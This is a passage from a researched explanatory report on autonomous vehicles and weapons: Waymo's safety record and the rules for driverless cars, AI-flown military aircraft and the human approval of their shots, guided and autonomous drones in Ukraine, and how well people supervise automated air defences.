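These results leave little doubt that Waymo's taxis crash less than the average driver on the streets where they operate. They are much weaker evidence about freeways, which Waymo left out of the human benchmark because its cars had driven too few miles on them for a fair comparison. Crash rates also don't count dangerous driving that ends without a collision, such as driving through a construction site full of workers. They would not have revealed the November problem, because none of the 11 closed-lane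 incidents involved a collision.

The average driver is also a fairly easy standard to beat, since some drivers are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo would like to compare its cars with sober, attentive drivers, but nobody records how many miles such people drive. It also doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths, for which it says it still has too few miles. Reimer adds that some of the miles, like Tesla's, were driven with versions of the software that no longer exist. The safety record also reflects the combined performance of the cars and the remote agents.

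### Which rules require a person?

No federal standard requires an American car to have a human driver. The federal safety standards cover equipment, and manufacturers certify their own vehicles. But some of the standards assume a human driver. The one for car brakes, for example, has long required a foot-operated control.

Waymo avoids the difficulty by leaving the steering wheel and pedals in its taxis. A company that wants to remove them can ask NHTSA for an exemption from federal safety standards, as Amazon's Zoox has done, or certify that its car meets the standards without them, as Tesla did with the Cybercab. The law has capped ordinary exemptions at 2,500 vehicles a year for each manufacturer, so a company relying on one would need nearly two years to build a fleet the size of Waymo's. Federal standards do not cover remote assistance. Markey's office found that each company had in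 effect decided for itself how much delay in the remote connection was safe.

The states decide whether a car may drive with nobody in it. California has separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment, and a company that wants to charge passengers also needs permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission. Nuro, another self-driving company, told Markey that the California DMV also reviews its remote assistants based in the state and adds them to its permits. Texas now requires its own authorisation for commercial services, as Tesla's case shows.

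California's system is stricter than Texas's used to be, but it meant that in November the DMV could close the freeways to Waymo without affecting its city service. If the agency had only been able to grant or revoke a permit, it would have had to choose between tolerating the incursions and taking Waymo's taxis off the road throughout the state.

### The level 3 car that few people bought

Europe and Japan apply United Nations vehicle regulations, which the United States does not. UN Regulation No. 157, in force since January 2021, covers level 3 driving on motorways and requires a driver to be in the driver's seat with the belt fastened. The car must check that the driver is available to take over. If the driver does not respond to a request to do so, the system normally waits at least ten seconds before it begins to stop the car.

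A broader UN regulation would also cover cars with no driver. The working party that drafted it approved the text in January 2026 and sent it to the UN's forum on vehicle rules for a vote in June. New UN regulations come into force at least six months after adoption, so this one could not take effect before the very end of 2026.

Mercedes-Benz was the first company to get a car approved under Regulation No. 157. Its Drive Pilot system went on sale in Germany in 2022 and later in California and Nevada. On suitable motorways, the driver could watch a film while the car drove. The system needed expensive equipment, with a lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance), backup steering and brakes, and a sensor in the wheel arch to detect a wet road. It worked only in good conditions and at no more than 60 km/h at first and 95 km/h from 2025, so it was mainly useful in traffic jams.

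The UN regulation had allowed 130 km/h since January 2023, but Mercedes had not yet shown that Drive Pilot could drive safely at that speed. In January 2026, Mercedes dropped Drive Pilot from the updated S-Class, its flagship saloon, because few customers wanted it and it cost too much to make. The company focused instead on a level 2 system that works in many more places. In July, IIHS described level 3 cars as very rare.

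Drive Pilot had permission, hardware and a working system, but the product still failed. Most buyers would rather have a car that does more of the driving under supervision than one that does a little of it alone. A taxi company makes the opposite choice because it saves no money until it can remove the driver.

### How many helpers does China require?

China's largest robotaxi service is Apollo Go, owned by the search company Baidu. Baidu reported more than 250,000 fully driverless rides a week in October 2025, a scale similar to Waymo's. Unlike Waymo's staff, Apollo Go's staff can drive a stranded car remotely.

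Chinese rules are also more explicit about remote staffing. Trial guidelines issued by the Ministry of Transport in December 2023 allow driverless taxis in city-designated areas, with at least one remote safety officer for every three cars. At that ratio, the 3,000 cars Waymo had in February 2026 would have needed 1,000 people on duty instead of 70. Waymo's safety record suggests that a good system can manage with far fewer, but an operator in China could not cut its staff that far under the guidelines, however well its software drove.

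## Can optionally manned military aircraft already fight without a pilot?

Several military aircraft can fly with nobody aboard, and both of the US Air Force's new fighter drones have fired a missile. But a person still has to approve each shot, and no public test has shown one of these drones finding and identifying an enemy by itself. A robotaxi only has to drive, but a fighter has to fly, outmanoeuvre its opponents and decide when to shoot. Software that can do one of these may still need a person for the others.

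Flying without a crew is the oldest of these abilities. In 2013 Boeing flew a retired F-16 with an empty cockpit, and the Air Force has since used such jets as targets for its own missiles. They can take off, turn and land without a pilot, but would probably lose a fight.

### Teaching software to dogfight

The Air Force's X-62A VISTA is a two-seat F-16 with a computer that lets experimental software take over the flight controls. Since 2022 it has carried AI agents, programs that learn to fly by practising in simulators. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, wanted to know whether pilots could trust such a program in a dogfight, a close-range fight in which each aircraft tries to get behind the other.

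In 2020 DARPA invited eight companies to a tournament of simulated dogfights. The winning AI agent then beat an experienced fighter pilot in all five rounds. It had an advantage no real pilot has, because the simulator gave it the exact position of its opponent.

Differences in humidity and wind make the transition from simulation to a real jet very difficult, Heather Penney told Air & Space Forces Magazine. Penney is a former F-16 pilot who helped write the framework for grading the autonomy of military aircraft. AI agents first flew the X-62A in December 2022, when they completed 12 test flights in 16 days, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory. According to *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024), DARPA's agent faced simulated opponents and used simulated weapons in its early flights.

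DARPA's programme had made 21 flights by September 2023. During that time, engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software (Kohler, 2024, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*). That averages nearly 5,000 lines per flight, so the early flights, like taxi miles driven on older software, are weak evidence about the final version.

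In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a crewed F-16. It started with defensive manoeuvres, then moved on to attacking ones, and finally the two jets flew head-on at each other. They came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 mph, just over a second from colliding if that was their combined speed.

The Pentagon did not disclose who won, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024). Frank Kendall, then the Air Force secretary, said in December 2023 that AI "wins routinely" in DARPA's comparisons of crewed and uncrewed fighters, at least as the agency had set up the test. *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* (Copp, 2024) reported that he rode in the X-62A in May 2024 while it pursued a crewed jet at more than 550 mph.

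Safety pilots in the X-62A could switch the agent off but never had to during the dogfights, so these flights are better evidence that software can operate alone than most supervised driving is. Still, the agents had an easier task than a pilot has in a war. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the X-62A did not use real sensors, fly in contested environments, face uncooperative opponents, or attempt any mission other than air combat.

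The Air Force Test Pilot School began to fill the first of these gaps in April 2026. It gave the X-62A an infrared pod, which detects the heat of other aircraft, and an agent used the live data to intercept a T-38 training jet. The agent made 27 intercepts in eight flights, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). Each one put the X-62A in a good tactical position, but Lockheed Martin does not mention any shots, even simulated ones. The agent also did not have to work out whether the T-38 was an enemy. The X-62A will get a radar and better network communications in its next round of upgrades, according to Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*.

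Some ordinary F-16s now have a switch between human and AI control. DARPA (2026) announced in July that it and the Air Force were testing a kit for these jets at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. The kit does not change the F-16's core software, but it includes specialised hardware, so an F-16 without the kit is limited by its hardware. An F-16 with the kit still carries a pilot, who monitors the AI agent and can take over. James Valpiani, the general who managed the programme, said that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI would perform in a real war and how far people could trust it.

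### A helicopter and a bomber

Sikorsky's optionally piloted Black Hawk flew for about half an hour with nobody aboard over Fort Campbell, Kentucky, in February 2022. At an Army exercise in Arizona that October, its pilots landed, handed control to the computer and climbed out, and the helicopter then flew a supply mission by itself.

Sikorsky had first replaced this Black Hawk's mechanical flight controls with electronic ones that a computer can operate. Most of the Army's Black Hawks still have mechanical controls, so a software update alone would not let them fly without a pilot. The Black Hawk is also mainly a transport helicopter, and neither of these demonstrations involved weapons. The flights are no evidence that it could choose and attack a target, though delivering blood or ammunition without risking a crew is useful to an army.

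In October 2025 Sikorsky unveiled the U-Hawk, a version of the Black Hawk that has a cargo door in place of the cockpit and so cannot be flown by an onboard crew.

The B-21, the Air Force's new stealth bomber, is much further from flying without a crew, based on public information. The Air Force says it is designed to fly with or without a crew, but in 2022 a spokesperson said the service had only provided for the possibility of uncrewed flight and had not decided to do it. The B-21 first flew in November 2023, with a crew, and the Air Force has not announced any uncrewed flights.

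So much of the B-21 programme is secret that outsiders cannot tell whether the bomber lacks the software or equipment to fight without a crew, or whether the Air Force simply hasn't decided to use it that way. The B-21 will carry nuclear as well as conventional weapons, which gives the Air Force a strong reason to keep people aboard even if the software is ready.

### Aircraft and software sold separately

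The aircraft that come closest to fighting without a pilot have no cockpit. The Air Force calls them Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), jets that will accompany crewed fighters and carry extra missiles for them. General Atomics builds the YFQ-42A and Anduril builds the YFQ-44A. (The Y marks a prototype, and the production models are the FQ-42 and FQ-44.) Both prototypes first flew in 2025.

Each aircraft runs two layers of software. Flight autonomy keeps the aircraft stable and on course, so the manufacturer has to tailor it to that aircraft. Mission autonomy determines how to carry out a task, such as patrolling an area or approaching a target. Aerospace America reported that the operator gives the aircraft a goal instead of steering it, which lets one person manage several aircraft at once.

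The Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, a standard owned by the Air Force, connects the two layers. It defines how mission software exchanges data and commands with the rest of the aircraft, so that one company's software can run on another company's jet. In February 2026 the Air Force showed that the standard worked on both prototypes, using software from RTX Collins on the YFQ-42A and from Shield AI on the YFQ-44A, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem*.

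Preparing a new package still takes a lot of work. The software company writes it with a development kit that fits the standard, and the aircraft's manufacturer then integrates it with the flight software, as Mobility Engineering Technology's *Air Force Validates Software Architecture for Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program* explains. Before Shield AI's package flew, engineers from Shield AI and Anduril tested it with Anduril's flight software, first in many simulations and then with real hardware, according to MilitaryLeak (2026).

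After that, changing packages can be very easy. On 24 February 2026, the YFQ-44A flew with Shield AI's software and then switched to Anduril's without landing, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight*. The switch took only a change of setting because engineers had already integrated both packages.

The Air Force has long wanted to move even faster. In 2022 Heather Pringle, the general who then ran its research laboratory, said she wanted crews to be able to "code in the morning, fly in the afternoon", according to TWZ's *Autonomy With Limits Essential For Future Drones Air Force Generals Say*.

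In June 2026 the Air Force ordered both aircraft into production, with a plan to buy more than 150 by the end of the decade. By September it wanted a fleet of at least 500 by 2032, according to *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032* (Trevithick, 2026). It has not yet chosen the software. It approved six companies to sell mission autonomy software and is paying three of them, Anduril, RTX Collins and Shield AI, to compete in the first of two six-month rounds. It expects to choose a main supplier by summer 2027, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*.

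So the Air Force ordered the aircraft about a year before it expects to choose their main tactical software. Tesla's customers also bought cars in 2016 and waited for the self-driving software, but the Air Force has protected itself better. It will pay the full licence fee only if the aircraft's operators find the software useful, and it can buy from another of the six companies if the first choice disappoints.

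### How a person approves a shot

The Air Force tested the prototypes in stages before firing missiles from them. The aircraft first carried inert missiles so that engineers could check how they handled. The engineers then tested the data link between the aircraft and the weapon, and checked in simulation that the aircraft carried out an operator's commands precisely.

In July 2026, over the Mojave Desert, the YFQ-44A fired an AIM-120, a radar-guided missile that crewed fighters also use, at a target that existed only as data. Anduril told Breaking Defense (2026) that the aircraft took off, its software received a target track (a running record of the target's position and movement), an operator ordered it to engage, and it fired. The YFQ-42A also fired its first AIM-120 at a digital target, in a test that the Air Force announced on 30 November (Stassis, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first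 CCA to fire air-to-air munition*).

In its statement on the July test, *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, the U.S. Air Force said that "CCA will not autonomously employ weapons" and that the decision to release a weapon "remains exclusively with a human operator". These aircraft therefore have a human in the loop for firing, although they largely fly themselves.

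In the same statement, General Dale White, who oversees the Pentagon's major weapons programmes, said the aircraft could "execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". This fits the Air Force's rule if the pilot approves one target and the aircraft gets into position and launches the missile. It fits much less well if the pilot can approve every aircraft of a certain type in an area and leave the software to choose among them. Anduril's account of the July test describes the first arrangement, but White did not explain which parameters a pilot may set.

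The rule predates the aircraft. In 2022, when the Air Force was still planning the programme, Major General Scott Jobe told reporters, "I'm not going to have this robot go out and just start shooting things." He did not see how a drone that chose its own targets could be effective while respecting American values and the law of armed conflict.

The operator can be in another aircraft. In October 2026, an F-22 pilot gave an FQ-44 high-level directions from the cockpit (Stassis, 2026, *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*). A month earlier, the Air Force was still preparing to use the drones in a large exercise for the first time (Trevithick, 2026, *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise*). It therefore has little experience of how pilots direct these aircraft during a complicated battle.

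Kendall has argued that human approval is too slow. "If a human being is in the loop, you will lose," he said in December 2023. He thought people could watch the AI but would lose if they tried to intervene, because even the best pilot takes a few tenths of a second to react.

That is a serious problem in a dogfight but a smaller one for the AIM-120, which pilots can fire at targets too far away to see. A missile that averages 2,000 mph takes 54 seconds to travel 30 miles, so a second spent approving the shot makes little difference. The delay would matter more if one pilot had to approve shots from several drones at once, or had to send the approval over a slow or jammed link.

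Australia has gone further than the United States by destroying a real target. In December 2025 its MQ-28A Ghost Bat, an uncrewed jet built by Boeing, shot down a jet-powered target drone with an AIM-120 missile, according to Defense-Aerospace's *MQ-28A Ghost Bat Completes First Live AIM-120 AMRAAM Air-to-Air Shot at Woomera*. The Ghost Bat could evidently get into position and fire the missile, but by Boeing's account it relied on a crewed F/A-18F fighter to find and track the target and on an operator aboard an E-7A radar aircraft to authorise the shot.

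### What if the Air Force removed the approval step?

Judging by the July test, the YFQ-44A could probably still fire at a target track if the Air Force deleted the approval step from its software, since the operator only gave the order at that point. In this narrow sense, the limit is a software setting that the Air Force keeps in place with a rule. But the aircraft would still need something to identify which tracks belonged to enemies.

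| Aircraft | Flown with nobody aboard? | Weapons in the tests described here | What keeps it from fighting alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-62A | No, safety pilots stay aboard | Simulated | Capability, and no radar yet |
| Optionally piloted Black Hawk | Yes, in 2022 | None | No demonstrated ability to attack |
| B-21 | No such flight announced | None without a crew | Unknown, and no decision to fly it empty |
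| YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A | Yes | AIM-120s fired at digital targets | Permission, and unproven ability to identify targets |
| MQ-28A Ghost Bat | Yes | AIM-120 destroyed a target drone | Human authorisation, and unproven ability to identify targets |

Identifying an aircraft from many miles away is hard. Friendly military aircraft carry transponders that answer a coded radio signal, but an aircraft that doesn't answer could be a friendly jet with a damaged transponder or a civilian aircraft without military equipment. Pilots therefore also consider where the aircraft came from, how it is behaving and what other crews report. Tests with digital targets don't measure this judgement, because the engineers who create the targets have already decided that they are enemies.

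An aircraft that gets its tracks from others also needs a working data link. Today's remotely piloted drones are very vulnerable to losing their links. A drone that loses its link may fly in a triangle until it runs low on fuel and then go home, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The new aircraft can do more without contact, since nobody has to steer them. But under the Air Force's rule, an aircraft that has lost contact cannot get permission to attack a new target. Jamming has already led the makers of small attack drones in Ukraine to turn to software that can finish an attack without the operator.

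Better onboard sensors would make the aircraft less dependent on the link for finding targets. The X-62A's infrared intercepts are a step in that direction, but an aircraft that can follow a heat source still has to identify it.

The Air Force would also need a way to test the aircraft's decisions, which is much harder than testing how it flies. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes software that keeps an aircraft within set safety limits. The software passed all 14 tests on the X-62A in September 2024, including some in which the pilot tried to break the limits. A person was flying, so these tests did not show how well the software would restrain an AI agent. In April 2026, the Test Pilot School tried out stricter safety rules for autonomous aircraft.

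Engineers can code a rule such as "stay above 5,000 feet" and check it against the altimeter, but they can't do the same with "attack only enemy aircraft", because the aircraft may not have enough information to determine whether a target is an enemy. They also can't reproduce on a test range every mix of friendly, hostile and civilian aircraft that might occur in a war.

Until recently, the Air Force did not allow machine learning to control an aircraft's flight because of the risk. DARPA's team had to develop new ways to train and test its agents before anyone could formally verify them, which means proving mathematically that the software will always obey a given rule. Without such a proof, engineers have to repeat at least some tests whenever the software changes substantially.

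## What has the war in Ukraine shown about drones that lose their operator?

When jamming cuts the radio link to an attack drone in Ukraine, software on board can often finish the attack. In most of these attacks, a pilot has already found and marked the target. But Russia and Ukraine have both tested drones that choose their own targets. Ukrainian investigators say that a Russian drone of this kind killed three people in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026.

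### Why jamming leads to autonomy

Most small attack drones in this war are first-person-view (FPV) drones. The pilot watches live video from the drone's camera and steers the drone into the target, where it explodes. The video and the pilot's commands travel by radio, and a jammer blocks them by broadcasting stronger signals on the same frequencies.

Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to Ukraine's government, describes two forms of Russian jamming in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. Large jammers with their own generators disrupt radio over wide areas. Small portable ones protect a radius of 200 to 300 metres around a valuable vehicle or gun. A drone flying at 100 km/h crosses 300 metres in about 11 seconds, which is when the pilot has to make the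 final corrections.

The link can also fail without Russian jamming. Hills and buildings block the signal as the drone descends, and Ukrainian jammers often interfere with Ukrainian drones. Even a working link can delay the signal by two or three seconds, and a truck travelling at 60 km/h moves 33 to 50 metres in that time.

Terminal guidance is onboard software that steers the drone over the last stretch of the attack by following the target in the camera's picture, so the drone no longer needs its link to the operator at that point. *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (LB.ua, October 2026), a Ukrainian report, explained why jamming may be losing its effect as such software spreads, and discussed dummy targets as another defence.

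### From the pilot's decision to the explosion

Drone manufacturers told CSIS that the VGI-9 is one of the most widely used guidance systems. The operator enters a PIN before each mission, and an enemy who captures the drone can't use its targeting function without the PIN. The pilot then flies towards the front while the screen shows how badly jamming is affecting the link. If the link starts to fail, the pilot can turn on a cruise control that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it has passed through the jammed area.

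Suppose the pilot now spots a Russian truck. She checks it in an enlarged corner of the picture and locks the system onto it, and the drone begins its final approach. A few seconds later, a jammer on the truck cuts the link, but the drone carries on and hits the truck. It can do this even if the truck is moving at up to 80 km/h. If the link had lasted, she could still have nudged the drone towards a particular part of the truck.

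The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, makes a similar module, with a camera and a small computer, for $50 to $100. After the pilot flips a switch, one algorithm tracks the target and another flies the drone, while a neural network keeps redrawing the target's outline. An FPV drone without such a module is limited by its hardware, but adding one removes that limit at little cost.

The pilot approved the attack by locking onto the truck, so the weapon had a human in the loop. An operator similarly approved the target in the YFQ-44A's missile test. CSIS describes a drone in this last stretch as flying "without a human in the loop", which is true of the steering but not of the choice of target.

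The pilot loses the chance to change her mind. If she locks on from a kilometre away, a drone flying at 100 km/h takes 36 seconds to arrive. In that time the soldiers in the truck could surrender or a civilian car could stop beside it, and she could not see this or call the drone back. Artillery crews accept a similar risk whenever they fire a shell.

When a drone searches for its own target, the software classifies a shape as an enemy truck, and nobody checks the target before the drone attacks.

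A drone flying without a radio link does not necessarily choose its own target. Ukraine's long-range drones may follow more than 1,000 waypoints into Russia, comparing the ground below with stored images. Nobody steers them in flight, but people choose the target, such as a factory or airfield, before launch.

In some intermediate systems, the software suggests a target and the pilot approves it. *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* (Кузаков and Мартищенко, 2026) quotes an admirer of software that can spot a target from a kilometre away and draw a box around it when the pilot may not see it at all. The pilot is still in the loop, but her approval adds little if she can see only the box.

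### How often do the drones hit?

The best-known figures come from Bondar's study, which found that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of drone strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%, and that an attack often needed one or two drones instead of eight or nine. The two findings are consistent, because if each drone hits with probability *p*, one hit takes an average of 1/*p* drones, which is 8.3 at 12% and 1.3 at 75%.

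These figures are estimates, and some of the people who supplied them had products to sell. Bondar relied on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. Front-line operators told CSIS that FPV missions typically succeed 10 to 15% of the time, and that even highly skilled pilots reach only 30 to 50%. Guidance that succeeds 75% of the time would roughly double the skilled pilots' rate, a much smaller gain than the headline figures suggest.

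The definition of a hit also matters. Ukrainian forces expect a guided drone to strike within a "reasonable radius". The VGI-9 usually reaches a tank but may miss the weak point where a small charge could destroy it, so some hits only disable the tank. A skilled pilot with a good link can aim for the weak point.

Newer public figures show how many guided drones governments are buying, but not how often they hit. Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features in 2024, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million it built that year. *Germany Finances 50,000 US-Ukrainian FPV Drones for Ukraine* (Chiu, 2026) reported in July 2026 that Germany was paying for 50,000 drones made by the Ukrainian company SkyFall, with targeting software from the American company Auterion. Germany presumably thinks the software works, but outsiders can't judge from the order how well it works. *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner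 i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026) reported that in June, pilots were still flying Ukraine's drones by hand until the last stretch of each flight.

### When is onboard guidance worth having?

Guidance can be worth having even if it aims worse than a pilot. Suppose a pilot hits 60% of the time with a working link, but the link survives only 30% of sorties. The pilot's overall success rate is

0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, or 18%.

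Now suppose that onboard guidance hits 50% of the time with or without a link. If the link survives with probability *s*, guidance does better when

0.6*s* < 0.5, so *s* < 0.83.

The pilot is the better choice only if the link survives at least 83% of the time. These numbers are made up for illustration, but the pilot's 18% is within the range CSIS gives for drones without guidance.

This comparison overstates the benefit of terminal guidance, because the pilot needs a link to find the target and lock on. Let *a* be the chance that the link lasts until lock-on and *b* the chance that it then lasts until impact, so *s* = *ab*. The pilot alone succeeds with probability 0.6*ab*, and terminal guidance with probability 0.5*a*. If *a* is 0.6 and *b* is 0.5, the link still survives 30% of sorties and the pilot alone still succeeds 18% of the time, but terminal guidance raises the success rate only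 to 30%.

The 83% threshold therefore applies to *b*, how often the link survives the last stretch. Guidance is most useful against the small jammers around a target, because a pilot can now lock on from about a kilometre away in combat, well outside the jammers' range. It doesn't help a drone that loses its link before the pilot has seen a target. This is also a reason to be cautious about the 70–80% figure. If it counts every drone launched, the link must have lasted until lock-on at least 70% of the time, even if guidance never missed.

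If a jammer cuts the link earlier, there is a reason to let the drone find its own target. If the software finds the right target on a fraction *q* of flights and then hits it half the time, it succeeds with probability 0.5*q*. In the example, that beats terminal guidance when *q* is above 60%. But when *q* is 60%, the drone fails to find the right target on 40% of flights. On those flights it might find nothing, or it might attack a civilian lorry or a Ukrainian tank, and all of these count equally as failures in the formula.

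### The drones that trail a cable

Fibre-optic drones use hardware to defeat jamming and still have a human pilot. The drone unwinds a thin glass fibre that carries the video and commands, so there is no radio signal to jam. In September 2026, *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reported that these made up 70% of the drones Ukraine's National Guard was using, up from about a fifth.

In the example above, a cable that stays intact on more than 83% of flights would beat the onboard guidance. It also lets the pilot watch the target until the drone hits it, and call off the attack if something changes. But the spool takes up weight that could have gone to explosives, its length limits how far the drone can fly, and the fibre can snag or break.

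Fibre-optic cable removes much of the need for autonomy as a defence against jamming, but each drone on a cable still needs a pilot for the whole flight, and Ukraine is short of soldiers. *One pilot, five bombers* (Mukhina, 2026) describes efforts to let one operator run several drones at once. Autonomy would also let pilots work from farther away, which would make them safer from Russia's Rubicon drone unit, which has made killing them a priority.

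### Drones that choose their own targets

On 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Ukrainian experts think the drone was autonomous, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation. They note that it flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and each had a small Nvidia computer called a Jetson Orin.

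According to the Ukrainian account, operators programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station, where its software would choose the final target. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that Russia had trained the drone to recognise propane tanks. The drone failed to get around a nearby building and exploded there.

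Reporters photographed the computers in the wreckage of two other drones from these attacks, and Nvidia confirmed from the pictures that they were Jetson Orins. These cost a few hundred dollars and are easy to buy from resellers. But the computer and the missing antennas show only that nobody was flying the drone. The drone could have used the same equipment to follow stored images to a fixed point.

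The claim that the drone selects targets depends on its code. Ukrainian experts say the computer was unencrypted and that its code listed the kinds of object to attack. The code is strong evidence if they read it correctly, but their account comes from one side in the war, and the newspaper did not show wreckage from the drone that killed the three people.

Bondar called it the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians. Nover's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* reports that in 2025 she had said "killer robots" were not yet in use in Ukraine.

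Human approval might not have saved anyone. Russian operators had already decided to attack a petrol station in a city, and a person watching the video might well have picked the same tanks. A pilot might even have steered around the building and caused a larger explosion.

Mykhailo Fedorov, who was Ukraine's defence minister for the first half of 2026, said after losing his job that Ukraine had carried out test strikes in Russian-occupied Crimea with a similar drone, which chooses its targets without a radio link. Ukraine was not mass-producing it, according to *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says* (2026), a New York Times article. Fedorov's account is somewhat credible because he ran the ministry, but he has also long promoted such weapons. Nobody has published wreckage or code from these strikes.

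The evidence for an older Ukrainian case is much weaker. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) reports a claim by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone developer, that in mid-2024 ten drones near the town of Chasiv Yar cut their own communications, searched for Russian soldiers and killed some of them. He called this "Terminator mode". Ukraine's government has not confirmed his account.

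People have made such claims before. In 2021 a United Nations panel of experts reported that forces in Libya had used Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones against retreating troops the previous year, and described the drones as able to attack without a data link. Many news stories called this the first attack by an autonomous weapon, though the panel did not establish that any Kargu-2 had chosen its own target or killed anybody. The manufacturer said an operator had to order each attack. A later news agency story, preserved on One News Page as *Drone advances in Ukraine could bring dawn of killer robots*, reported no confirmed case of a country using robots that had killed entirely on their own.

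### Why Ukraine keeps a person in the loop

Ukrainian officials told CSIS that they want as much autonomy as possible in everything except the decision to attack. Officially, Ukraine does not field weapons that select and engage targets by themselves. The restriction seems to concern who chooses the target. Small Wars Journal says that Ukraine prohibits AI in the final stage of an attack, but that can't be right as stated, because Ukraine buys large numbers of terminal guidance systems, which use AI in that stage.

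One practical reason for keeping the pilot is that AI trained on plenty of footage of Russian tanks "still misses quite a lot of stuff that people are able to see", according to an officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*. He expected this to improve with time. In September 2026, УНН's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* also reported that AI could not yet fully replace the operator.

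Manufacturers are more optimistic. Merlin Hipp, whose German company Lancelot Systems works with Ukraine, told Euromaidan Press that its model identifies Russian targets with over 80% certainty and would soon match the best pilots. But a model with 80% certainty may be right less than 80% of the time, especially when the enemy is trying to fool it. After Ukrainian drones attacked Russian airfields in 2025, Russia repainted some of its aircraft and put tyres on them, which may cause errors in software trained on pictures of ordinary planes.

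A drone that mistakes a Ukrainian tank for a Russian one could destroy it and kill its crew, a greater loss to Ukraine than a drone that misses its target. Both armies use versions of the Soviet T-72, so recognising the type of tank does not show whose it is. Many Ukrainians are wary of autonomous weapons because they fear such mistakes, according to Euromaidan Press. A pilot may know from her orders or from other units where Ukrainian vehicles are, but a drone that has lost its link can't get that information from her.

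Fedorov told Kramer in May 2026 that "the risks are not as high as you think", and his aides added that the technology mostly identifies equipment, not soldiers (*Enter the killer robots*). In June he called cheap drones that find and destroy targets "the next step", partly because he expected Russia to find defences against Ukraine's current drones, according to dev.ua's *Fedorov* (2026). Some commanders have resisted his plans, but Kramer describes their complaint as about how fast machines can replace infantry, which is a separate question from whether a person should approve each attack.

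For now, Ukraine's drones are limited in choosing targets both by what they can do and by what they are permitted to do. Hardware may not be a limit for long. The Fourth Law says it can run target recognition on very cheap computers, and it plans to combine this with its guidance system so that a pilot only has to launch a drone and mark a point on the map. If the recognition becomes good enough, drones could be able to attack without a pilot's approval, and whether they require it could become a setting.

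## How well do people supervise machines that can act without them?

People are poor at supervising a machine that is almost always right, and they can do little to correct it when it is their only source of information about the situation. In 2003, American Patriot missile units shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen, although people could have stopped both attacks. But people also make terrible mistakes without such machines, so human supervision can still be worthwhile.

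### Air defences with an automatic mode

In air defence, the choice between human approval and automatic fire has been a setting for decades.

The US Army's Patriot system uses a radar and a control station to direct missiles against aircraft and other missiles. Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, describes its two modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, Patriot doesn't fire until an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

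Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there were no airliners to hit by mistake. Patriot works in much busier airspace. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to manage each step of an interception, so crews switched to automatic against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, and the Army came out of the war very confident in that mode.

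Many US Navy ships carry the Aegis weapon system, which can track more than 100 targets at once, according to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* fact file. Before a deployment, the crew writes "doctrine statements", which are if-then rules about a target's speed, course, height and identity. Aegis can follow these rules up to and including launching a missile. Montgomery (2019) explains in *Trust in the Machine* that the Navy normally requires a human to approve the launch, and the crew can also disable the launchers with a keyed switch.

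Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that defends a ship against missiles that have got past its other defences. If it can hit a missile from about 1.5 kilometres away, and the missile flies at 300 metres per second, the crew has about five seconds to act before the missile reaches the ship.

| System | With human approval | Automatic |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot | Fires only after an operator authorises it | Fires unless an operator stops it |
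| Aegis | Recommends a response, and the crew decides | Launches when a target meets rules the crew wrote earlier |
| Phalanx | Recommends firing, and the operator fires | Chooses the target, fires and checks whether it has destroyed it |

Montgomery, a Navy commander, interviewed Aegis operators about why the Navy keeps a person in the loop. They thought the decision to kill belonged to the ship's captain. They also didn't fully trust Aegis, partly because they didn't understand how their own doctrine statements would interact. She worries that this caution could sink a ship. In her fictional example, a crew in the South China Sea has less than five seconds to react to supersonic missiles, and the launchers are switched off.

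### The Tornado

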